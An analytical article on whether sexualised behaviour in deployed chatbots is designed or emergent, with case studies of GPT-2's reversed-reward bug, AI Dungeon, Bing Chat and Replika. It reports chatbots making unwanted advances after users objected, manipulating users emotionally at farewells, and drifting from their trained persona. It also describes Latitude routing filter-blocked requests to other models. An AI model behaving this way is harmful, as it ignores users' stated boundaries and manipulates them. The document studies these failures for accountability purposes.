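# Intended and emergent sexualised behaviour in deployed AI chatbots

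## What it means for a chatbot's sexual behaviour to be intended

AI chatbots are programs that converse with people in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, which learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next and can therefore continue a conversation. Companies sell some chatbots as general assistants (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok) and others as friends, partners or casts of fictional characters (Replika, Character.AI). Both sorts have engaged in sexualised behaviour, which covers flirtation, sexual advances, sexual roleplay, and sexual images that a chatbot sends or requests. Some users want this and pay for it, while others complain bitterly about it. It is often hard to tell what part the company played, because several pieces of technology together produce each reply and no employee writes it.

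In an invented case, an adult has set her companion app to "friend". One evening she types that work was awful and that she is staying in alone. The chatbot sympathises, tells her it has missed her and asks what she is wearing. She changes the subject. A few messages later it offers her a photo, which arrives blurred, and when she taps it a subscription page opens.

Real complaints are much like this. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) analysed 800 Google Play reviews that complained of unwanted sexual behaviour by Replika. Some reviewers described advances despite the "friend" setting, and some described blurred images followed by an advertisement for the paid plan. In an interview for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a user of another companion said that it "turns every topic into something sexual".

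At least six explanations fit the invented exchange. The company may have written a flirtatious persona and used it in every mode. Raters may have scored warm replies highly during training, which gradually made the chatbot's replies romantic. The training text may contain many stories in which a confession of loneliness leads to a kiss. The user may have flirted with the chatbot last month, and the app may have saved that conversation. A filter that normally stops such messages may have failed, or someone may have loosened it. Or a product team may have wanted a photo offer to appear around the tenth message, whatever the conversation was about. Several of these could be true at once, and the exchange would look the same under any of them.

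### The layers of a deployed chatbot

The six explanations correspond to six layers of the product. The bottom layer is the pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text in books, websites and forums by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. Popular training datasets contain large quantities of sexually explicit material, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a commission of the Virginia legislature. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes pretraining as learning to simulate a large cast of characters, real and fictional. These presumably include lovers and seducers. A developer can reduce the amount of sexual material by filtering the text before training starts.

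The next stage, fine-tuning, trains the existing model further on selected examples or ratings. It usually turns the model's large cast of characters into one default character, a polite assistant. A developer can use it to discourage sexual replies, or to produce them on purpose by training on romantic dialogue. It can also produce them by accident. According to Marks and colleagues, if training rewards reply *y* to message *x*, the chatbot's character becomes more like the sort of person who would say *y* on hearing *x*. They cite experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm humans. This did not happen when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. The experiments did not concern sex, but the same reasoning suggests that ratings that favour affection might make a chatbot act like a suitor. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes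 the company's own efforts to shape a model's character as "more of an art than a science".

Fine-tuning also does not erase what a model learned in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions in the internal activity of the language model OLMo-3 that correspond to character traits, and these appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Later training changed how strongly the traits showed but did not erase the directions. The paper covered only four traits, so applying its findings to flirtation is a guess.

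Before the user's first message, the model receives the operator's instructions, called a system prompt. On a companion app, these normally include a persona with a name, a temperament and a relationship to the user. A single line can make the same model flirt instead of tutor, or forbid it from flirting. People outside the company can also write personas. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots and violence against women and girls, describes "character cards", portable files that set a character's personality and relationship style. People write a card on one service, share it on a forum and run it on another service.

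The chat's memory is another layer. With each new message, the app sends the model the conversation so far, sometimes with notes from earlier days, so old flirtation can resurface. Forgetting matters too. One reviewer in Namvarpour and colleagues' sample had told Replika that they had a boyfriend and wanted only friendship, but still reported sexual talk on the second day.

A conversation can also pull a model away from its trained character when nobody has mentioned sex. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles inside three language models and found one main direction of variation, with the default assistant near one end. In Gemma 2 27B, one of the three, "romantic" was among the five roles at the far end. Coding questions and how-to requests kept the models close to the assistant, while emotional disclosures reliably moved them away. The researchers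 could limit the resulting harm by keeping the models' internal activity within its normal range. They did not measure flirtation, and many characters unlike the assistant are not romantic. Still, when a lonely user confides in a companion chatbot, the conversation is close to the kind in which they saw drift.

A content filter may block or hide a message after the model has written it. It cannot explain why a model wrote a sexual advance, though a looser filter can explain why users start to see more of them. Users often cannot tell a change in the filter from a change in the model. Some of the Reddit posts in *Technically Love* (2026) treat a companion's new sexual restraint as a change of personality when the cause was a change of policy. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) reports that on Character.AI, which restricted its chatbots' replies, complaints of too little sexual content far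 outnumbered complaints of unwanted advances.

The last layer is ordinary software, including the image generator, relationship menu, notifications and pricing. Of the 800 reviews that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, 106 mentioned unwanted exchanges of photos and 93 described sexual or romantic overtures that led to a subscription offer. Intention is easier to infer at this layer because someone at the company had to build the payment page, whereas a language model may drift into flirtation without anyone planning it. The reviews cannot show whether the model's words or a timer triggered the offer.

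Different companies may control the six layers. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that one firm may pretrain a model, another fine-tune it and a third offer it to the public. A firm that rents a model may run it with weaker filters than the original developer would use. In such cases, "the developer" is several organisations, which may have intended different things.

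### Developer conduct and initiation

People disputing such cases tend to confuse what the developer did with who initiated, meaning who made the first sexual turn in the conversation.

Behaviour is *specified* if the developer wrote it into the product, for example in a persona, a feature or a paid tier. It is *permitted* if the developer's rules allow it without requiring it. *Emergent* behaviour arises from training or use without anyone having specified it. (AI researchers also use the word in a different sense, for abilities that appear as models grow.) The developer may not know about emergent behaviour. If the developer discovers it and then keeps it, sells it or builds on it, the behaviour is *adopted*.

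In each of these situations, either the user or the chatbot can start the sexual exchange, which gives eight cells. The examples are invented, and all the users in them are adults.

| What the developer did | The user makes the first sexual turn | The chatbot makes the first sexual turn |
|---|---|---|
| Specified it | A subscriber to a "romantic partner" tier opens with a flirtatious line, and the persona flirts back as its instructions require. | The system prompt tells the persona to start flirting within ten messages, and it does. |
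| Permitted it | The rules allow love scenes between adults. A user begins one and the chatbot plays along. | The rules let fictional characters make a pass. In a user's story about two colleagues, one of them does. |
| Adopted it | Staff discover that users have been drawing the chatbot into sexual roleplay that nobody planned, and the company moves it into the paid tier. | Staff notice unprompted advances, find that the users who receive them stay longer, and leave the model alone. |
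| Did not know of it | A user coaxes a homework helper into flirting. The company has never tested for this. | A recipe assistant propositions someone who mentioned cooking for one. The company has yet to hear of it. |

A company's position changes completely depending on whether it intended the chatbot's sexual behaviour, even though the conversations may be identical word for word. When a company answers a complaint with "the user asked for it", or the complainant replies that the chatbot started it, they are saying who initiated the exchange, not whether the company intended the chatbot to behave that way.

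Researchers have so far paid more attention to who initiates the behaviour than to whether the developer intended it. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) sorts harmful Replika conversations by who initiated the harm and how directly the chatbot took part, because initiation affects how people assign accountability. McGlynn and colleagues distinguish "chatbot-driven" abuse, which the chatbot starts, from "chatbot-simulated" abuse, in which the user starts a roleplay and the chatbot joins in. Both schemes describe what happened to the user without recording what the developer decided.

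Some cases do not fit neatly into the grid. User-elicited behaviour, which appears because the user asked for it or steered towards it, is broader than user initiation. For example, a user can spend twenty minutes on compliments and romantic scene-setting before the chatbot makes the first openly sexual remark. A developer may also learn of a behaviour, try to remove it and fail. At first, the developer knows about the behaviour but has not adopted it, though after a year of half-hearted fixes it may be fair to say that the developer has kept it. One product can also occupy several rows at once or move between them, which is part of the difficulty in classifying Replika, whose purpose is itself disputed.

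### Whose intention?

A language model may have no intentions of its own, but people may still have intended its behaviour. Ayres and Balkin write that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do, and conclude that the inquiry has to move to the people who design, train and deploy them. In the interviews for *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, many participants blamed companies and developers, while others blamed the model or the user. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let the law treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular purposes, but they too keep that separate from the question of who should answer for it.

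It makes some sense to say that a companion chatbot "wants" to seduce its user, in the way that Iago wants to ruin Othello. Marks and colleagues find it reasonable to discuss the goals of a simulated character, but are much warier of ascribing goals to the model that simulates it. The company's aims are separate from both, and we can't establish them by studying the persona's goals, just as we can't establish Shakespeare's aims by studying Iago's motives.

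Developers can also intend a behaviour under one description but not under another. A developer who instructs a chatbot to "be affectionate and keep the conversation going" intends it to be affectionate. Whether they also intend it to proposition a user who had chosen "friend" depends on what they expected the instruction to do. Calling the proposition "emergent" can mislead, because the word sounds like "unforeseeable".

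JCOTS notes that chatbots generate their replies probabilistically, so even developers do not know in advance how one will answer a given message. This applies to single replies, but the total over many replies can be predictable. Suppose a companion app sends a million replies a day, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an unwanted advance (both numbers are invented). The developer can expect about 100 unwanted advances a day without knowing which replies will contain them. If the replies are independent, the chance of a day without any is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000,000, or about e^−100, which is effectively zero.

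An emergent behaviour can be unpredictable in every instance but entirely foreseeable across many conversations. How foreseeable it is depends on what the developer knew about the training text, whether it tested the chatbot, and when the behaviour occurred, since each public incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Ayres and Balkin would hold designers responsible for misuse that a reasonable designer would expect. Their worked examples are defamation and copyright, and courts and regulators have had to develop their own tests for sexual behaviour.

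### Five kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on where a case belongs in the grid.

- Documents, such as content rules, persona texts, advertisements and price lists, can show what a company specified or permitted, at least on paper.
- Internal messages can show who knew of a behaviour, when they knew, and why they kept it or removed it.
- Conversation logs, the stored records of chats, can show who made the first sexual turn and what led up to it, provided the record preserves edits, regenerated replies and filter actions.
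- Tests can show what a system does under conditions that the tester controls, whether in an experiment or in red-teaming, the deliberate search for behaviour that the developer or the public would not want.
- Product changes over time can show whether a behaviour grows or shrinks when the company replaces a model, adds a feature or tightens a filter.

Outsiders rarely see internal documents and messages, although Meta's internal rules did reach the public, so most research works from the outside. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play the user on six companion apps, exchange four rounds of messages and then say goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells, the apps answered 37% with an emotional tactic such as a guilt appeal or a teasing hint. The researchers included a wellness app, Flourish, as a contrast case. They studied manipulation,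 but the same design would also work for sexual behaviour. If one app flirts and another stays friendly after the same opening, the flirting cannot be explained entirely by the general nature of language models. Such a test still cannot show whether an employee wrote the tactic or the model picked it up from its training text.

Outside evidence is also a poor guide to a behaviour's base rate, meaning how often it occurs in ordinary use. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* counts 1,678 instances of sexual misconduct in 35,390 excerpts from Replika chats, but users chose which excerpts to post on Reddit, and people post what is striking. Namvarpour and colleagues found that complaints of sexual harassment made up at most 2.97% of Replika's reviews in any month, but this doesn't measure how many conversations involved harassment. The rate in ordinary use could be much higher or much lower than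 either study's figure.

Outsiders can establish a company's motive for sexualised chatbot behaviour more easily than they can show that the company decided on it. McGlynn and colleagues attribute companions' unwanted sexual messages to "deliberate design" meant to hold the user's attention. They may well be right, since these companies earn money from engagement. But they used public information, without internal platform data, and they also acknowledge that chatbots sometimes act in ways their designers did not fully foresee. Showing that a company made a decision requires a company rule or message, or failing those, a product change with a clear before and after. Even evidence from a product change can be unclear. Complaints about Replika surged around the time its avatars gained the ability to send selfies, and fell once the company restricted sexual features in early 2023, but press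 coverage of the chatbot's sexual behaviour appeared in the same period and may have changed what people chose to write about.

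## Accidents: OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment, AI Dungeon and Bing Chat

OpenAI, Latitude and Microsoft have each published an account of how unwanted sexual or romantic behaviour got into one of their systems. OpenAI published its account in 2019, about an experimental language model. Latitude, a games company in Utah, later did the same for its text game AI Dungeon, and in February 2023 Microsoft explained why the chatbot in its Bing search engine had been giving strange replies. Companies have a motive for calling such behaviour unintended, so their accounts need checking against other evidence.

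### A reversed sign in GPT-2's training

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI used human preferences to try to make GPT-2 continue passages from books more cheerfully (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). GPT-2 was an early language model that continued whatever text it received. The researchers showed raters four continuations at a time and asked them to pick the most positive and happy one. They told raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive.

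From these choices the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, which gives a score r to any continuation y of an opening x. They then adjusted GPT-2 to earn high scores. Training on a score alone tends to go wrong, because some strings of words score well and mean nothing. When the researchers tried it with an automatic measure of sentiment, GPT-2 produced exclamation marks and the word "easily" over and over. They therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from normal language, and trained the model to maximise

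R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here ρ(y|x) is the probability the original model gives the continuation, π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If the model in training makes a continuation more probable than the original did, the logarithm is positive and R falls. The logarithm's average over the output of the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

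While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Had the bug simply reversed the whole of R, training would have maximised

−R = −r + β log(π/ρ)

This objective favours low scores, but it also favours drift, so the model should have ended up writing gibberish. According to Ziegler and colleagues, however, the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. They do not print the faulty formula. The version that fits their description reverses the penalty a second time, which restores it:

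R′ = −r − β log(π/ρ)

The bug made training push the model towards the lowest scores while still keeping it close to ordinary prose. Under the correct objective, the optimal model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ·e^(r/β). The bug changes this to ρ·e^(−r/β). The table applies both formulas to four invented continuations, with β = 1.

| Continuation | Original probability | Score r | Probability after correct training | Probability after the bug |
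|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 50% | +2 | 95% | 1% |
| Gloomy | 49% | −1 | 5% | 25% |
| Sexually explicit | 1% | −6 | under 0.001% | 74% |
| Gibberish | one in a trillion | −6 | almost zero | almost zero |

In this example, gibberish scores as badly as explicit text, but the original model almost never produces gibberish, and the penalty keeps it rare. Explicit text is fluent and the original model occasionally produces it, so it comes to dominate the output.

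In the real run, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem when training had finished. They suggested that any rater could have halted the run if there had been a mechanism like the cord that lets Toyota's factory workers stop a production line. This implies that the raters could see what was happening.

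Because of the rule against sexual content, the reward model had learned to give such text very low scores, and the bug then trained GPT-2 to produce the lowest-scoring text. In the grid's terms, the model made the first sexual turn every time and the developer did not know. This was a research run, and OpenAI never deployed the model.

The researchers' account is the only evidence outsiders have of the bug, but there is little reason to doubt it. The result is what the objective would be expected to produce, the behaviour contradicted the written instructions to raters, and OpenAI described the episode in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) when it could easily have left it out.

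### AI Dungeon's stories and its players

In AI Dungeon, which Latitude launched in December 2019, a player types what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. The game first ran on GPT-2, fine-tuned on text that included amateur interactive fiction from the web. In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a much stronger model rented from OpenAI.

Some players soon found that AI Dungeon wrote sexual content fluently, and they liked this. Others complained that it introduced sexual themes unprompted. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), this could happen when a player mounted a dragon just to travel. Within days of the launch, Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton wrote on the game's Reddit forum that players had sent him examples that made them deeply uncomfortable, and that the company was working on a filter. In the game's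 early months, players also reported that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

Part of the cause was in the fine-tuning stories. Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters* concedes that players found "unsafe data" in them and that the company should have screened the text better. Latitude does not define the phrase, but uses it to explain why the game broke a rule against depicting the sexual exploitation of children, so the data presumably included such depictions. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but the game still generated unsafe content. The company attributes this to more unsafe data in OpenAI's base model. It does not explain how it examined a model that OpenAI controlled, and may have inferred the data's contents from the model's output.

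Walton's post shows that he was already answering complaints about unwanted sexual content seven months before GPT-3 arrived. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) is therefore wrong to date the content problems to GPT-3's arrival, which would point to the base model as the main cause. The early complaints don't show that the fine-tuning stories were the main cause either, because GPT-2 had also learned from a great deal of web text.

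Player demand is the other possible explanation for the sexual content, and a security flaw provided evidence about it. In April 2021 a researcher using the name AetherDevSecOps discovered that outsiders could read private adventures, and downloaded those created over about four days. Latitude later confirmed the access. The researcher's report, *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), analysed 188,000 adventures containing 3.9 million player inputs. In 31.4% of the adventures, the player used at least one word with only a sexual meaning. The figure was 46.3% when ambiguous words were included.

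The researcher regarded both figures as lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. Sexual play was clearly common, but the data don't support the report's conclusion that almost half of the "userbase" took part, because the researcher counted adventures, up to five per player, rather than players.

The figures also can't show whether the player or the model introduced the sexual content, because the analysis covered only what players typed. An adventure contained about 21 typed inputs on average, and one listed word in any of them was enough for the adventure to be counted. A player who used a listed word to object to the model's sexual content would count the same as one who introduced it, while a player who silently deleted an unwanted advance would not count. The original download included the model's replies and might have answered the question, but the researcher deleted it to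 protect the players' privacy.

Even complete logs would not show how much of the sexual content came from the training data and how much from player demand. A language model continues the story so far, so an explicit sentence from the player makes an explicit continuation more likely, which in turn gives the player something to respond to. Players could also remove suggestions they disliked, so the saved stories already reflected their tastes. The fine-tuning stories came from people who, like the players, wrote interactive fiction for fun. If such writers often included sex in their stories, the model would learn to do the same, and the game would attract players who wanted it.

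Latitude could have run a better-controlled test without players by giving the same neutral openings to the base model, the original fine-tuned model and the cleaned one, and counting how often each produced sexual content. Later experiments on the side effects of fine-tuning use roughly this method.

The companies acted in April 2021, when OpenAI reported that a new monitoring system had detected players generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked Latitude to deal with this immediately. Wired reported that OpenAI had until then exempted Latitude from the content filters it required of most customers. Latitude, however, says that it noticed such stories early in 2021 and approached OpenAI itself, and that OpenAI then let it choose between quickly building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence.

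Latitude built its own filter and first tested it on 26 April, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content*. The filter flagged an "8-year-old laptop", and in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, players said it had blocked a scene in which a character hugged their kids goodbye before work. Latitude banned some players by mistake, including some for text the model had written. Its staff read flagged private stories until August 2021. OpenAI also had contract workers label AI Dungeon text for a system to detect sexual content involving children. According to Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident*, one of these workers posted about 100 excerpts on the forum 4chan.

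Latitude promised to keep supporting sexual content between adults. Techdirt reports that it later began sending requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to its own models, so that players could carry on. AI Dungeon therefore belongs in several rows of the grid. Neither OpenAI nor Latitude wanted sexual content about children, but Latitude permitted the adult content that players asked for. It arguably also adopted that content, since it seems to have set out to make a fantasy game and then kept a popular use that it had not planned.

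AI Dungeon's unrequested turns to adult content come closest to an accident. Latitude tried to reduce them with an optional "safe mode" that blocked suggestions containing certain words. Some players thought this improved the erotic writing, because the model used euphemisms instead.

### Bing Chat and the length of a conversation

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot inside Bing. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, the chatbot said it loved him, which is at the mild end of sexualised behaviour. Roose wrote that the conversation unsettled him so much that he could not sleep.

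According to GeekWire, Roose's column appeared the morning after Microsoft's first explanation, so the explanation concerns strange replies in general. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked by users into replies outside its "designed tone". The company suspected that this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone.

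Both causes are plausible, because the model works from the whole conversation. As the conversation grows, Microsoft's instructions make up a smaller share of the text. The model also continues from its own replies, so a slightly affectionate answer can naturally lead to a more affectionate one. A user who discusses feelings for two hours gives it plenty of emotional language to mirror. Microsoft's second explanation shifts some of the responsibility to the user, and the company added that the problem took "a lot of prompting".

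Long chats could also produce more bad replies simply because they contain more replies. If every reply had the same 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong (an invented number), 0.5% of five-turn chats would contain at least one bad reply, compared with 4.9% of fifty-turn chats, even though the model wasn't drifting. Evidence of drift would have to show that later replies are more likely to go wrong than earlier ones.

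Lu and colleagues later found that drift in other models depended on what the user talked about. If Bing's model behaved similarly, a long session about the user's feelings was riskier than one about spreadsheets, which was fairly safe.

On 17 February Microsoft, in a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one reply, and the context had to be cleared after each session. Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If every reply carried the same risk, ten sessions of five turns would be as risky as one session of fifty, and the session limit would help only by reducing how much people chatted. The five-turn limit therefore suggests that Microsoft believed the risk grew as a session went on.

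The cap is much weaker evidence about why the behaviour grew. Ending a session after five turns keeps the model from losing track of the questions, gives the user less time to steer it, and prevents its replies from building on one another. The cap would work whichever of these problems was the cause, so it doesn't show which one was.

Within days, Microsoft raised the limit to six turns. It also let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" tones. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports a later increase to 15 turns, the length at which the company had originally noticed trouble. If length alone had caused the trouble, it should have returned, but Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes the Bing team as saying that it was still improving the model. Because the model,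 the tone settings and the limit all changed within weeks, an outsider could not credit any improvement to one of them.

A third Microsoft post, *The new Bing and Edge*, explains why the company had missed the problem. It describes the cap as a response to "a handful of cases" and says that internal testing would not typically find such long chats. This supports the claim that nobody planned the declarations of love, but it also means that Microsoft released the chatbot to the public without much testing of the conditions in which it misbehaved.

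### How well the marks of an accident fit

An accident should have a traceable mechanism and bring the developer no benefit, and the developer should correct it promptly. The GPT-2 run meets all three conditions, while AI Dungeon and Bing Chat meet them only in part.

Microsoft suggested two mechanisms for Bing Chat's behaviour, prefaced with "we believe". Latitude found a real fault in AI Dungeon's training stories, but fixing it did not end the problem. Tracing behaviour to a mechanism is not enough to show that it was an accident. An instruction to flirt in a persona's system prompt is also traceable, but it would show that the behaviour was intended. The GPT-2 case is convincing because the cause was a coding mistake that defeated the researchers' written instructions.

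OpenAI did not benefit from its accident, which ruined a training run. Microsoft's new search engine was the subject of an embarrassing column. But in the post explaining the strange replies, Microsoft also welcomed "social entertainment" as a use it had not fully foreseen, and many users wanted their long chats back. Latitude benefited from adult stories, which were a popular use of its subscription game, but the stories about children put its access to OpenAI's models at risk. Since a company can profit from behaviour it never planned, these benefits are poor evidence of whether the company planned it.

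How a company corrects the behaviour is better evidence of its intent, particularly when the correction is against the company's interests. Microsoft annoyed users by restricting its new product, Bing Chat, two days after first explaining the problem. Latitude's record with AI Dungeon is worse. Within days of the launch, Walton promised a filter, but Latitude took about 16 months to switch on the one that OpenAI had demanded, and players had been reporting sexual scenes with children for much of that time. Latitude's objection to those scenes is believable, because its staff had already banned players for generating them. Its failure to stop the model from writing them for so long is much harder to call an accident.

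## Replika: was sexual roleplay a product or an accident?

Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Luka, had built a chatbot from a dead friend's text messages before she launched the companion app Replika in 2017 to offer anyone an artificial friend. By early 2023, some users considered themselves married to their companions. That February, the companions began refusing sexual roleplay, which left many users distraught. Kuyda, then Luka's chief executive, said she had never built Replika for sexual roleplay, but a former colleague said sex had been part of the business.

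### Two accounts from inside the company

Tong reported both accounts for Reuters in March 2023, in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* Kuyda disputed that Replika had lured users with promises of sex, saying that the company "never promised any adult content" and that customers had found their own way to unfiltered conversations. Artem Rodichev, a former head of AI at Replika who had worked there for seven years, said that sexting and roleplay were part of the business model, and that the company emphasised such content once it realised this could raise subscriptions. Neither was neutral, since Kuyda was defending her company during a scandal and Rodichev was by then running another chatbot company, Ex-human.

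Kuyda was mostly talking about why she built the app, and Rodichev about what the company did later, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. They could both be right if users started the sexual roleplay and the company then adopted it. The accounts do conflict over whether the company promoted it.

Kuyda gave a longer history in The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, a podcast interview recorded partly after the removal. She said that in the early years about 90% of the product was scripts and stored replies, with a language model generating the rest, and that by 2023 the proportions had reversed. When some users took the app in a sexual direction, around 2018, the company's first reaction was not to allow it. Then users wrote in about disabilities, bereavements and unhappy relationships, and the company "just kind of let it be there".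 She said this was long before Luka began charging.

By Kuyda's account, Luka knew about the sexual roleplay for roughly five years and kept it, which is enough to make the behaviour adopted. She denied that the company also sold it or built on it, but that question is still open. She said none of Luka's product changes had gone in a sexual direction, and listed virtual homes, better memory and exercises designed with clinical psychologists. She also argued that a company that wanted to focus on adult content could make tens of millions of dollars a month. But a company can profit from sexual content without devoting itself to it, and her estimate shows that she knew how strong the demand was.

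New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* reports instead that people started using Replika for sex almost immediately and that the company "rolled out new features accordingly".

### Prices, pictures and advertisements

*Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it* (Taylor, 2022) described users setting their relationship status to "romantic partner" in January 2022. A year later, Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023) reported that free users stayed in the "friend" zone, while Luka's $69.99 subscription unlocked romantic relationships with flirting, sexting and erotic roleplay. Tong gives the same price per year and reports that 250,000 of Replika's 2 million users were paying.

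The app offered the romantic setting only to paying subscribers, so someone at Luka decided to charge for romance. Luka may not have intended to charge for sex, though, because it could have sold a "romantic partner" without specifying how the language model should behave in that role.

This defence does not cover the erotic pictures among the "selfies" that Replika's avatars could send users from around September 2022. Vice reports that a Reddit user traced the "spicy selfies" to a database of illustrations with entries for skin colour and pose. Someone had to obtain these pictures, label them and write the code that sent them. Kuyda told Reuters that the company had run a short-lived experiment with "hot selfies", which she did not consider sexual because the avatars were not fully naked. The avatars may have worn underwear because Apple can remove an app from its store for nudity. The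 feature contradicts her claim that no product change had gone in a sexual direction.

Luka also advertised the app's sexual content. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* describes a social media campaign in late 2022 that offered "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay". (NSFW, "not suitable for work", is internet shorthand for sexual material.) A spokesperson told PC Gamer that a single advertisement focused on romance had run for less than two weeks and would not run again. PC Gamer had seen several formats and thought this played down the number and reach of the advertisements. Vice also describes more than one, on Instagram and TikTok. Kuyda conceded to Reuters that the company had briefly run digital ads for "NSFW" pictures, but said that most of its advertising presented Replika as a helpful friend.

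She told the podcast that Luka had moved away from advertising about mental wellness because it did not want to attract emotionally vulnerable people. This reason may explain why the company dropped its old message, but not why it chose "NSFW pics" as a new one.

The advertisements are good evidence that Luka knew about the sexual roleplay and expected it to attract customers. They support Rodichev's account and make it hard to accept that the company "never promised" adult content. They are much weaker evidence about how Luka trained its language model, because a marketing team can advertise behaviour that the engineers didn't plan.

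### Eight hundred complaints

Some Replika users wanted sexual roleplay, while others complained of unwanted advances from the same product. To study the complaints, Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 English-language reviews from the American Google Play Store, posted between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed 51,730 that were very short or fairly long, the long ones to save money on the analysis. An automatic classifier then picked out 35,105 reviews with negative sentiment. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by Replika. Human annotators checked the flagged reviews and rejected 240, which left 800.

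The check removed false positives, but nobody reread the 34,065 negative reviews that GPT-3.5 had not flagged. On a trial set of 500 reviews, its labels agreed with the human ones at a kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). GPT-3.5 probably missed some complaints, and the length limit will have excluded some of the most detailed ones.

The researchers then sorted the 800 reviews by what had happened.

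| Complaint | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Replika sent or requested unwanted photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| A sexual approach led to a subscription offer | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety settings or commands failed | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances began early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| A roleplay became uncomfortable | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

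One review could fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Each share would be higher if the reviews too vague to classify were left out. Among the 483 reviews with enough detail, 37% described advances that continued after the user objected.

These percentages are shares of complaints, not of users. *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, a summary from the researchers' own university, Drexel, wrongly reports that "22% of users" experienced persistent disregard for their boundaries. The 800 complaints, about 0.5% of all the reviews collected, don't give a base rate either, because the researchers had no figures for how many conversations took place.

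The sample also deliberately leaves out people who enjoyed the advances. It can show what went wrong for some users, but not whether Replika flirted more with people who wanted it to. The researchers had no conversation logs, so they could not check who first made a conversation sexual. They also reworded the reviews they quoted to protect the reviewers' privacy, which means the exact phrases in those quotations cannot show whether Replika was using a script.

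### Blurred pictures and the "brother" setting

The complaints about blurred pictures that led to an advertisement for the paid plan point to a feature that programmers built. The app had to select an image, check whether the user had paid, blur the image if not, and open a sales page. Blurring a picture instead of withholding it makes sense only if the user is supposed to want to see it. Luka had built a way to sell subscriptions with sexual images, whatever prompted the app to send a particular one.

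Vice's reporter found that her Replika's messages didn't always match the pictures it sent. After she paid and made it her girlfriend, it sent lewd pictures unprompted. When she asked for more, it said it would send them "in a few minutes", but nothing came until the next day, when it sent a cartoon of a toad. Presumably the language model had generated a plausible reply but had no control over the software that sent the images.

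The case is less clear when a subscription offer followed a sexual message rather than a picture. According to Namvarpour and colleagues, the reviews suggest that Replika used simple keyword detection to flag content for premium users. One reviewer complained of being unable even to mention a somewhat sexual problem without paying. With such a system, the model could make an emergent sexual advance, and the keyword check could then trigger a subscription offer that Luka had specified. If the reviewers were right about the keywords, though, Luka could already detect at least some sexual messages in the free version and was using this to sell subscriptions.

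Replika's advances in "friend" mode could have been intended or accidental. Vice's reporter used the free version first, and her "friend" flirted aggressively and asked several times for romantic roleplay. Luka may have wanted free users to sample the paid relationship, or the model may have learned to flirt, with little effect from the setting.

Complaints from paying users are slight evidence against the idea that Replika's advances were a sales tactic. Namvarpour and colleagues report that users who had paid for the "sibling" or "mentor" setting received advances too, including one who had chosen "brother" to prevent them. A tactic for getting free users to subscribe has no obvious reason to continue after they have paid, especially if they chose a non-romantic setting. Some users of the "romantic partner" setting also found Replika far more aggressive than they wanted. A model that flirts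 with everybody explains these complaints better than a sales plan does, although Luka might have thought that flirtation would keep subscribers from leaving.

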